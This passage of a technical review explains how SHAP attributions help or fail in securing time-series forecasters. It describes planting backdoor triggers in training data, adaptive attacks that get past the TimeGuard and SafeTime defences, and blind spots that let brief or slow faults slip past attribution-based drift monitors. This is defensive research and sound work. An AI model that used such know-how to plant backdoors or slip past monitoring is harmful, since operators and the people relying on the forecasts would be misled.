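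In one test of TempShap on real data, Zhao and colleagues deleted readings in order of importance and recorded how quickly the forecasts got worse for 27 trained models. When they filled the gaps with training averages, TempShap's ranking beat the simple method of removing one reading at a time in 26 of the 27 cases. When they filled the gaps with values estimated from the remaining readings, it did so in only 11. TempShap itself uses training averages as replacements, which may explain part of its success when the gaps were filled the same way.

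## Forecasting models: poisoned training data and corrupted inputs

The tests on industrial plants assumed that the detector was sound and only its readings were false. Forecasting models can receive false readings too, but an attacker can also corrupt the model itself by poisoning its training data, which requires different checks.

### How a backdoor corrupts a forecast

A forecasting model learns from a long record by predicting each stretch from the one before it, so the record supplies both the inputs and the right answers. To plant a backdoor, an attacker edits the record at scattered points, usually in only some of the variables, so that false values follow a chosen pattern, called the trigger. A model trained on this record forecasts normally until the trigger appears. A traffic model might then predict a clear road in the middle of rush hour. Ordinary accuracy tests miss the backdoor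 because the test data don't contain the trigger.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BACKTIME*, introduced the first attack of this kind on models that forecast several variables at once. Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models*, describe a European Space Agency competition in which more than 200 teams looked for triggers hidden in models of spacecraft telemetry. Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *TIMEGUARD*, point out that the competition provided clean data and clean models of the same design for comparison, an advantage most operators lack.

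### What attributions could show

Suppose a traffic forecaster with a backdoor adds 60 vehicles to its normal prediction only when the last three readings all match the trigger. If the baseline contains no part of the trigger, Shapley values split the 60 equally among the three readings, adding 20 to each reading's attribution. An operator might notice the large attributions.

On a clean input, the backdoor adds nothing to the forecast whichever readings SHAP replaces, so its attribution is zero. Auditors therefore cannot find it by examining clean forecasts, however many they check. The bank's auditors could discover their model's reliance on age because every client has an age, but a backdoor affects forecasts only when its trigger is present.

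There is a small exception if the background data come from the poisoned record. If 3% of the background windows end with the trigger, they raise the average forecast by 1.8 vehicles. A clean input lacks the trigger, so its last three readings each get an attribution of −0.6. This would be hard to spot among the ordinary attributions to recent readings.

Even when the trigger is present, the attributions are ambiguous. BackTime puts its trigger in the latest readings, which many forecasters rely on heavily anyway. A trigger can also affect a model that has no backdoor. In *The Target Betrays the Trigger*, Obioma, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried BackTime's triggers on forecasters trained on clean data. The share of forecasts closer to the attacker's target than to the truth was 11.5 percentage points higher with the trigger than without it.

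A brief search found no direct test of Shapley attributions against backdoors in time-series models. TrojanScope, a withdrawn conference submission that Nguyen and colleagues cite, is about interpretable backdoor detection in forecasting and may include such a test. Kalam and Poravi (2026), who reviewed about 60 studies, say that researchers have studied explainable AI less for time series than for images, text and tables. The competition's materials are public, so someone could use them to test whether attributions reveal a trigger better than the raw readings do.

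### Shapley values for neurons and words

Shapley values are more established as a defense against backdoors in image models, but there the players are neurons. *Few-shot Backdoor Defense Using Shapley Estimation* (2021) uses the attack's success rate as the payoff. The backdoor depends most on the neurons with the largest values, so removing them should disable it. *Test-Time Backdoor Defense via Detecting and Repairing* (2023) also looks for poisoned neurons and needs only 40 sampling iterations to estimate their values.

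Both papers use Shapley values to help repair the model, not to identify suspect inputs. The 2023 method does detect poisoned inputs, but in a separate step before it calculates the Shapley values. The 2021 method has to reconstruct the trigger before it can measure the attack's success, which it does by finding the smallest change that pushes images into each possible class. A forecaster can output any number, so this search would have no list of classes to work through.

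The closest evidence about inputs comes from text. Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, explain classifiers that work by voting. The system makes many copies of a text, hides random words in each, classifies every copy and returns the most common answer. If the text has $d$ words, the score for word $i$ is

$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{d}\,\Pr(\text{a copy gets the winning answer} \mid \text{word } i \text{ is visible}).$$

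Suppose a classifier labels a four-word review "positive" whenever a trigger word is visible and "negative" otherwise. If each copy shows three words, there are four possible copies, and three contain the trigger, so "positive" wins with 75% of the vote. The trigger scores 1/4. Each of the other words appears in three copies, two of which contain the trigger, so it scores 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/6. The four scores add up to 0.75, the winning share.

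These scores aren't Shapley values, but Wang and Jia prove that they rank the words in the same order. The votes already exist, so the scores take only about 0.03 seconds more to compute, while ordinary SHAP could need over a million runs of the underlying model. The paper also proves that, within limits, if an attacker changes the answer by altering a few words, at least one of those words will be among the top-ranked. Its experiments include backdoor attacks.

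The method may not work as well on continuous signals. Many text models accept a special symbol for a hidden word, but a gap in a sensor's readings looks like a fault. A trigger in a signal can also extend over several readings, so a copy may hide only part of it, which can't happen with a single trigger word. If each copy shows a fifth of the readings, a four-reading trigger is fully visible in only about one copy in 600. The vote might then defeat the backdoor, leaving no false answer to explain, but hiding so many readings could also ruin the forecast. The guarantee covers changes to a few words, whereas an attacker can slightly alter every reading in a signal.

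### TimeGuard: training on selected data

Nguyen and colleagues adapted 13 existing backdoor defences to forecasting. Three of them check inputs while the model is in use, as a SHAP-based alarm would. The best of these ranked a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random clean one only 55% of the time, averaged over three datasets and two attacks. The slowest took 278 seconds to process 200 samples of traffic data, compared with 2.5 seconds for the forecasts alone. These defences are therefore weak baselines for a SHAP-based alarm to beat. But when an attacker poisons only some of the variables, the healthy ones dilute the evidence, and the alarm could have the same difficulty.

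The researchers' own defence, TimeGuard, selects which stretches of the record to use during training, separately for each variable. It starts with stretches that pass two tests. One test uses a separate model that predicts the past from the future, and it favours stretches that are easy to predict backwards, because the attacker's link between the trigger and what follows it works less well in reverse. The other favours stretches that differ from their nearest neighbours, because successful backdoors tend to need many similar examples. TimeGuard then gradually adds more data, up to half of the record.

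The table shows its results against BackTime, averaged over three forecasting models. A greater distance from the attacker's chosen forecast is better.

| Data | Distance from attacker's forecast: no defence, TimeGuard | Error on clean inputs: no defence, TimeGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | 14.2, 39.3 | 17.6, 18.0 |
| Weather | 15.9, 66.5 | 10.8, 10.7 |
| Electricity transformer | 0.81, 1.44 | 1.11, 1.27 |

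These figures are forecast errors, not detection rates, so they don't measure how many healthy stretches TimeGuard wrongly left out. The harm from leaving them out appears in the error on clean inputs, which rose by about 3% on the traffic data but 14% on the transformer data. With a simpler attack, the rise on the transformer data was 8%. The paper's headline claim that clean error stays within 5% doesn't hold for every dataset. Training also took 58% longer.

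Nguyen and colleagues then designed an attack to pass both tests. TimeGuard still doubled the distance from the attacker's forecast, from 15.3 to 30.6.

### SafeTime: correcting the answers

Obioma and colleagues look for the false continuations instead of the trigger. Their method, SafeTime, relies on a limit that an attacker can't easily avoid. The planted continuations can vary, but they need something in common for the model to learn. A model trained to minimise squared error learns the average of what follows a pattern. If the planted continuations are 50, 60 and 70 vehicles too high, the model learns to forecast 60 too many. If they are too high as often as too low, with no pattern to the direction, the errors average out and the model learns no backdoor.

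SafeTime searches the record for unusual movements that recur within a variable or appear in several variables together. Because traffic normally rises every morning, the method compares each suspicious movement with the same time of day on other dates. It then replaces all the training targets for a flagged variable with estimates from the unflagged variables. The trigger stays in the inputs, but the model learns that ordinary behaviour follows it. SHAP couldn't have supplied this evidence, because it explains how a model uses its inputs, and the false continuations are in the training targets.

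The tests ran six forecasting models on three traffic datasets, one weather dataset and one electricity-use dataset. SafeTime found 2,759 of the 2,765 variables attacked with BackTime or with TDBA, which can delay the false continuation. SafeTime also wrongly flagged 124 healthy variables. The next table gives the share of forecasts that were closer to the attacker's target than to the truth.

| Attack | Trigger, no defence | Trigger, TimeGuard | Trigger, SafeTime | No trigger, no defence |
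|---|---|---|---|---|
| BackTime | 79.5% | 31.1% | 13.8% | 15.1% |
| TDBA | 54.0% | 55.1% | 32.0% | 35.5% |

The last column shows how often a forecast is nearer the target by chance. SafeTime reduced both attacks' success rates below that level. SafeTime's developers ran the comparison themselves, but they used TimeGuard's official code and published settings.

When SafeTime wrongly flags a variable, it replaces correct training answers with estimates. This usually did little harm. On the five unpoisoned datasets, it flagged 16 of 1,177 variables in total. The average error rose by at most 0.22% on four of the datasets, but by 4.4% on the weather data, where SafeTime flagged 8 of the 21 variables.

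The worst case also involved the weather data, but under a different attack. SafeTime correctly flagged six variables and wrongly flagged nine. That left only six from which to estimate the other 15, and the error on clean inputs tripled from 10.1 to 30.3. An operator with few sensors would need to check the flagged variables before retraining.

The researchers also tested an attacker who knew exactly how SafeTime worked and could try out each poisoned record against it. This attacker got one electricity variable past the defence with the backdoor almost intact, but only after giving up on the other 95. An operator who depends on a single critical forecast could still be vulnerable.

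### A forecast made from impossible readings

A sound forecasting model can also produce a bad forecast if its recent inputs are wrong. Some companies and researchers now use language models to turn SHAP values into written explanations. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether such explanations expose faulty inputs, using a model that predicts a household's weekly electricity use.

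The model is a collection of decision trees, not a recurrent network. Its inputs are consumption in each of the previous seven weeks, the week of the year and the number of public holidays. The researchers took 60 test weeks and made a corrupted version of each. They pushed the seven past consumption values far down in the colder months, when consumption should be high, and up in the warmer months.

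They then recalculated the forecasts and SHAP values from the false readings. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, wrote explanations for a reader with no technical background. The same two models judged whether each forecast was reliable, with no human participants. Both models are old by late 2026, so newer ones might do better.

The judges always saw the readings, the SHAP values and the forecaster's usual accuracy. They were instructed to consider whether the readings looked normal for the time of year. Only the written explanation was sometimes missing.

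| Inputs | Judged unreliable without the explanation | Judged unreliable with it |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 5% | 1.7% |
| Corrupted | 30% | 15% |

The judges accepted 70% of the corrupted forecasts even without the explanation, and 85% with it. DeepSeek-R1 flagged 55% without the explanation but only 29% with it, while GPT-4o flagged hardly any either way.

Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the text made the judges less able to detect bad forecasts. But it also made them less likely to reject good ones, so it may have just made them more willing to call any forecast reliable. The result for an operator is similar either way, because more bad forecasts are accepted.

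The judges' stated confidence on corrupted inputs barely changed, averaging 3.82 out of 5 without the explanation and 3.89 with it. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy. Without the explanation, judges who wrongly accepted a corrupted forecast were more confident (3.96 on average) than those who correctly rejected one (3.47).

The experiment doesn't show whether SHAP values helped or hurt, because the judges had them in every case. In a separate test, the judges estimated how large the error in a normal forecast would be. They were right 36% of the time without SHAP values and 38% with them, which isn't a significant difference.

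### Why the explanation was reassuring

SHAP values add up to the difference between the forecast and the baseline, however absurd the inputs are. A sentence such as "low consumption last week reduced the forecast" can therefore correctly describe the calculation even if last week's figure is impossible. Checking the sentence against the SHAP values will not reveal the error, because the two agree.

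Decision trees make extreme inputs harder to detect because they test only whether a reading is above or below certain thresholds, all within the range of the training data. A reading far below that range has the same effect as the lowest reading in it, so neither the forecast nor the SHAP values show how extreme it is. A recurrent network might instead produce a wild forecast, which would be easier to notice.

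The prompt for the explanations also included the forecaster's average error and other accuracy figures from the normal test data. In a published example from a normal week, GPT-4o used these figures to describe the model as having "reasonably solid reliability" and suggested a margin of 25 kWh. The forecast was off by 33 kWh. The prompt template supplies the same figures for every week, although they don't measure how the model performs on corrupted inputs. The template doesn't include the normal range of consumption.

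A written explanation may also be reassuring regardless of its content. When the judges estimated the size of errors, Lukassen and colleagues sometimes gave them an explanation written for a different week. Average confidence was 3.81 with no explanation, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the wrong one. Accuracy didn't differ significantly.

People may not react as these judges did, but earlier research gives some reason for concern. Lukassen and colleagues cite a study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept incorrect AI recommendations, and another by Jesus and colleagues in which SHAP and LIME explanations led to lower accuracy than the raw data alone.

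### What a range check would have caught

A program could have detected every corrupted week by comparing the latest past value with the highest and lowest on record. The researchers' code sets this value as follows, in kWh:

| Season | Corrupted value for the previous week | Recorded limit |
|---|---|---|
| Colder months | 46–56 | Minimum of about 64 |
| Warmer months | 323–333 | Maximum of about 273 |

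This check needs two comparisons and no explanation. It could raise a false alarm when consumption reaches a genuine new extreme, but an operator would probably want to know about that too. Lukassen and colleagues suggest a similar warning, based on the distribution of the training data, and would show it before the written explanation.

A milder error, such as a summer-like reading in January, could fall within the yearly limits, so the program would need separate limits for each season. Seasonal limits would still miss a meter stuck at a plausible value or a backdoor trigger made of ordinary-looking readings.

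## Deployed models: monitoring changes in attributions

A range check can catch a single impossible reading, like the corrupted electricity figures, but a gauge that reads slightly too high can stay within its normal range for months. An operator can find this kind of fault by comparing many recent readings with those from a reference period, often the one that supplied the training data.

The most direct check is to compare the model's accuracy in the two periods, but this requires the true outcomes. Google Cloud points out that in fraud detection these may arrive days, weeks or months after the prediction. Until then, the operator has only the model's inputs, its outputs and quantities calculated from them, such as attributions.

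### Telling two periods apart

Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, compared attributions from two periods in four steps:

1. Train the model on part of the reference data and set the rest aside.
2. Calculate SHAP values for the data set aside and for the new data.
3. Label each record's attributions as old or new, and train a classifier to predict the label from the attributions.
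4. Test the classifier on records left out of its training.

They scored the classifier by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random new record as more likely to be new than a random old one. A score near 0.5 means the classifier does no better than chance, so the attributions look alike in both periods. A higher score indicates what they call an explanation shift. They usually used a logistic regression as the classifier, which multiplies each attribution by a weight and adds the results. The weights therefore suggest which features' attributions have changed.

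Watson and colleagues used almost the same test to tell two medical networks apart on the same data. Monitoring a deployed model instead applies the test to one fixed model as its input data change.

Even a large change in the data may raise the AUC only a little. Mougan's doctoral thesis, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, describes a test in which half of the new records came from an ethnic group missing from the training data. The AUC ranged from 0.52 to about 0.63, depending on the model and the classifier.

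### Faults that matter to the model

In a linear model with independent inputs, the attribution to input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = a_i\,(x_i - \mu_i)$$

where $a_i$ is the input's weight and $\mu_i$ is its average. Suppose a model forecasts a building's electricity demand from temperature, with a weight of 2, and humidity, with a weight of 0.01. If the temperature sensor starts to read 10 units too high, its attribution rises by 20, and so does the forecast. The same fault in the humidity sensor changes both by only 0.1.

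A monitor that flags large changes in attribution will therefore detect the temperature fault and miss the humidity fault. This saves the forecasting team from investigating a problem that hardly affects them. But the humidity sensor is still broken, and the building's ventilation system may also depend on it, so attribution monitoring can't replace ordinary checks on the instruments.

Whether a monitor ignores the humidity fault depends on its test. If humidity has a standard deviation of about 5 units, its attribution has one of about 0.05, and the fault is two standard deviations in size in both the raw readings and the attributions. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which Mougan and colleagues used in some experiments, depends only on the order of the values, so it would detect the fault equally well in either. Only a weight of exactly zero would completely hide the fault in the attributions.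 An operator who wants to ignore unimportant faults can set the threshold in the forecast's units, such as an average change of 5 in any attribution.

### Attributions compared with inputs and outputs

Mougan and colleagues used simulated data to show how monitoring attributions can differ from monitoring inputs or outputs. In one simulation, they shifted a variable that had no effect on the outcome. The test on inputs detected the shift, but the tests on attributions and outputs didn't, because the model barely used that variable.

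In another simulation, the outcome was the product of two variables, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that each averaged zero, plus a little noise. The correlation between the variables rose from 0 to 0.2, but their individual distributions didn't change. Tests on the attributions found a very clear difference, while tests on the separate inputs found none. Shapley values split the product equally between the variables, so each attribution is about $x_1 x_2/2$, and its average rises from 0 to 0.1.

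Monitoring the outputs can miss a change too. Suppose a model adds two inputs, the first normally between 0 and 1 and the second between 1 and 2. If the inputs swap ranges, the outputs have the same distribution as before, but the average attribution to the first input rises by 1 and the average attribution to the second falls by 1.

By contrast, a change in the distribution of outputs always changes the attributions too. As with the drone detector, attributions contain no information beyond what is already in the inputs and the model, so they can help only by making the relevant changes easier to find.

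The thesis tests this by gradually increasing the size of a change and recording how closely each monitor's signal follows it. A score of 1 in the table means the signal rises in proportion to the change. The first column of scores comes from simulated data in which the correlation between two inputs changes. The others come from income data in which a growing share of people belong to an ethnic group missing from the training data.

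| Monitor | Changed correlation, boosted trees | New group, logistic regression | New group, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on attributions | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Distance between outputs | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Classifier on outputs | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Classifier on inputs | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on inputs | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Change in attribution ranking | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.81 |

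The classifier that used attributions did well throughout, but so did measuring the distance between outputs, which doesn't require SHAP. An operator who only wants an alarm could get nearly the same result from the outputs alone. Attributions are more useful when the operator also wants to know which inputs are responsible.

The comparison may also be unfair to the classifier trained on inputs. If it was a logistic regression, like the one trained on attributions, it could use only a weighted sum of the inputs. A change in correlation doesn't change the average of any such sum, so the classifier would have had trouble detecting it. A more flexible classifier might have done much better.

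The researchers also trained a model on 2014 census data from California to predict who had a commute of more than 20 minutes, then compared its attributions with those for each state in 2018. The attributions changed least for California. In the 2023 paper, they changed most for Puerto Rico, mainly because of citizenship status. For what appears to be the same task, the thesis reports the largest change in Kansas and highlights place of birth. The diagnosis may therefore depend on details of the set-up.

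All of these tests used tables of separate records. With a time series, a random split can put overlapping windows in both the training and the test data, as happened with the network-traffic records, and the classifier can then score well by recognising windows from the same afternoon. An operator should therefore split the data by time. Two ordinary weeks will also differ in weather, workload and other conditions, so the operator should compare the AUC with the AUCs for pairs of past periods in which nothing went wrong.

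The method also can't detect a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome if the inputs themselves stay the same. The model then produces the same attributions as before, even though its predictions are now wrong. Forecasting models partly avoid this problem because their inputs include past outcomes. If customers lose interest in a product, the fall in sales soon appears in the inputs of the model that forecasts those sales.

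### DriftGuard: SHAP after the alarm

Alam, Rahman and Sadeqa (2026), in *DriftGuard*, used SHAP to diagnose changes in a system that forecasts shop sales. They tested it on 30,490 time series of daily sales from ten Walmart stores, with 1,969 days in each series. The system has five modules:

1. A forecasting model, made of decision trees, predicts sales from past sales, prices and the calendar.
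2. For testing, a simulator adds a known disruption to the sales records.
3. Four detectors vote on whether something has changed. They compare recent forecast errors with earlier ones, test the inputs, look for unusual patterns in the errors, and add up the errors to find small but persistent ones. An alarm needs three votes.
4. SHAP compares the average attribution to each input before and after the change. The system combines the results by product, store and region.
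5. The system retrains the models that have deteriorated most, if the expected savings justify the cost.

The disruptions began on day 1,800 and affected a random fifth of the products. They included an immediate 20% drop in sales, a gradual decline, weaker holiday sales, a tripling of the normal fluctuations, and a change limited to one region.

The detectors caught 97.8% of the disruptions after an average of 4.2 days, with a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. SHAP did not affect these figures because it runs only after an alarm. Three of the four detectors use forecast errors, and any alarm needs at least two of those three. The system therefore suits a shop, which knows its sales by the end of the day, but not a bank that waits months for fraud to be confirmed.

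Retraining reduced the forecast error from 19.2% to 5.7%, close to the 4.8% before the disruptions. But Alam and colleagues choose which models to retrain by how much their errors have grown, and they don't test whether SHAP improves the result. They also conclude that SHAP identifies causes better than errors alone do, without measuring how accurate its diagnoses are.

The diagnostic rule treats a large positive change in average attribution as a sign that an input is increasing the error, so it can miss important negative changes. Suppose a linear model gives last week's sales a weight of 0.9, and those sales drop from 100 to 80. Their attribution falls by 18, and the rule would miss this change even though it is the most important one.

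Monitoring only average attributions can also miss a change. The volatility disruption triples the swings in sales without changing average sales, so in a linear model the average attribution to past sales stays the same. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the attributions would detect the wider spread.

Even a correct diagnosis might not be very informative here. All the disruptions altered the sales figures, so SHAP would tend to point to past sales whether the cause was a recession or a new competitor.

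### When the top features stay the same

Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, argue that SHAP attributions can look stable while a model deteriorates. They added noise to test data for two kinds of tree-based model and checked whether the same features still had the largest mean absolute attributions, in the same order.

The study compared SHAP with three other monitors. The first is a surrogate, a single decision tree that imitates the model's predictions. The second looks for changes in the joint distribution of the inputs, and the third estimates performance from the model's own confidence.

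In one test on simulated data, the model's AUC fell from 94.7% to 84.6%, but the top five features and their order didn't change, so an operator who monitored only that ranking would have missed the decline.

Other cases are less worrying. On household spending data, noise barely changed the top five features or the model's AUC. Zafar and colleagues count this as a change that SHAP failed to detect, but for someone who cares only about the model, SHAP's lack of response may have been correct, as with the faulty humidity sensor.

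The most striking results come from COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend. When the researchers altered age and race, the false-positive rate rose sharply in both groups they compared.

| Group | Accuracy before, after | False-positive rate before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Protected | 63.9%, 59.8% | 37.8%, 70.4% |
| Privileged | 68.0%, 63.6% | 10.2%, 36.2% |

SHAP's top features stayed largely the same, and age was never among the top five, but this doesn't show that the attributions themselves were stable. The false-positive rate can rise this much only if the model's scores change for many people, and when a score changes, so does the sum of its attributions. The ranking can stay the same even if every value changes, as when three average attributions double from 4, 2 and 1 to 8, 4 and 2. The results are therefore strong evidence against monitoring only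 the ranking, but they don't test the method of Mougan and colleagues, which uses all the values.

The surrogate tree reacted more often than SHAP, and the combined system raised an alert in all 22 cases. But every case involved changed data, so a system that always raised an alert would have done just as well. Single decision trees can also change a lot when the data change slightly, so the surrogate might react to an ordinary new sample. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to test for false alarms.

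### What cloud providers offer

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has offered attribution monitoring as a commercial service. According to AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production*, the service compares the ranking of features in live data with their ranking in the training data. It runs daily by default, although AWS's *Schedule Feature Attribute Drift Monitoring Jobs* gives an example that runs hourly.

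The comparison uses a measure called normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). If $a(f)$ is a feature's attribution in the training data, $f_i$ is the feature ranked $i$th there and $f'_i$ is the feature ranked $i$th in the live data, then

$$\text{NDCG} = \frac{\sum_i a(f'_i)/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_i a(f_i)/\log_2(i+1)}.$$

The score is 1 if the ranking hasn't changed, and the service raises an alert if it falls below 0.90. In AWS's example, a college admissions model has training attributions of 0.70 for test scores, 0.50 for grades and 0.05 for class rank. If the live data reverse this order, the score is 0.69.

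The threshold can miss large changes. Suppose the attribution to test scores falls from 0.70 to 0.10 while the other two stay the same. Grades move into first place and test scores into second, but the NDCG is still 0.93, so there is no alert. AWS's *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations* explains that an alert doesn't show which feature caused it because the score covers all the features together.

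AWS closed Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor to new customers on 30 July 2026. In *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change*, AWS says that its open-source replacement can also detect attribution drift. The migration instructions cover changes in inputs, accuracy and bias, but have no section on attributions.

Google Cloud's *Monitor feature attribution skew and drift* describes a service that compares each feature's attributions in live data with those in either the training data or earlier live data. The service runs every 24 hours by default and can run as often as once an hour. It analyzes each feature separately and, by default, sends an alert when the statistical distance between the two sets of attributions exceeds 0.3.

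Microsoft, like AWS, uses NDCG to compare current attributions with those from the training data. In late 2025, *Azure Machine Learning model monitoring* still listed this feature as a preview, which Microsoft doesn't recommend for production use. It advises customers to run monitors daily, weekly or monthly, depending on how quickly data accumulate.

These schedules suit lasting changes better than brief attacks. If someone falsifies the building's temperature by 10 units for ten minutes, its attribution rises by 20 during that time, but the daily average rises by only about 0.14.

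### Seasons, maintenance and retraining

Attributions also change when nothing is wrong. Google Cloud lists seasonal behaviour, changes in how a system records data, and updates to other models that supply inputs as causes. If the building's temperature averages 12 degrees over the year and 22 in July, the average attribution to temperature in July is (22 − 12) × 2 = 20, the same as the effect of the 10-unit sensor fault.

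The operator could compare this July with last July, but the weather or the equipment may have changed since then. Comparing each week with the weeks just before it reduces the seasonal effect but can hide a slow fault. Microsoft's example compares a seven-day window with the 24 days just before it. The midpoints are 15.5 days apart, so if the temperature sensor drifts upwards by 0.1 units a day, the monitor shows a steady difference of 3.1 in the attribution. After a year, the sensor reads 36.5 units too high, which adds 73 to the forecast, but the monitor still shows a difference of 3.1.

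Maintenance that fixes a problem can also trigger an alarm. If the temperature sensor read 3 units too low throughout the reference period, replacing it raises the attribution by 6. The new readings are correct, but the reference is out of date. The model may also need retraining, because it learned from the wrong readings.

Retraining changes the weights, so attributions from the old and new models aren't comparable. Suppose the temperature in a linear model was 10 units above the baseline in the reference period and is now 12 above it, and retraining has reduced its weight from 2 to 1.5. Its attribution falls from 20 to 18 even though the temperature has risen.

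| Model | Attribution in the reference period | Attribution in the recent period |
|---|---|---|
| Old, weight 2 | 20 | 24 |
| New, weight 1.5 | 15 | 18 |

A monitor that stored the old model's attributions would show a fall from 20 to 18, although the temperature had risen. The operator should instead compute attributions for both periods with the new model, which correctly shows a rise from 15 to 18. Both calculations need the same SHAP baseline, because Google Cloud's *Feature attributions for classification and regression* warns that switching baselines can change attributions significantly.

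### Finding out what caused the change

The operator can't use attributions to distinguish between a faulty sensor, an intruder and a heatwave if all three produce the same input temperatures, and so needs evidence from outside the model.

| Possible cause | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Real change | A separate thermometer shows the same rise |
| Faulty sensor | A separate thermometer disagrees, and the sensor's own memory holds the wrong value |
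| Altered data | The sensor's own memory holds the right value, but the model received a different one |
| Maintenance | The work log shows a repair or recalibration when the change began |
| Retraining | The version history shows a new model when the change began |

A software bug may have altered the data, so the operator also needs access logs to find out who or what changed the values. An intruder who warms the sensor with a hairdryer would leave the same evidence in the table as a fault, and the operator might be able to tell the two apart only with a camera or a record of who entered the room.

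True outcomes also show whether the model has become less accurate. AWS describes giving each prediction an identification number so that outcomes that arrive later can be matched to it. Outcomes can reveal a change in customers' behaviour that leaves the inputs and attributions unchanged, but they don't explain why accuracy has changed.

Forecasting makes this check harder, because the same instrument often supplies both the input and the outcome. If a tank gauge sticks at 50 cm, the model may learn from the recent readings to forecast 50 cm. The gauge will then record 50 cm as the outcome, so the measured error will fall to zero even if the tank is overflowing. To detect the fault, the operator needs a second gauge or a visual inspection of the tank.
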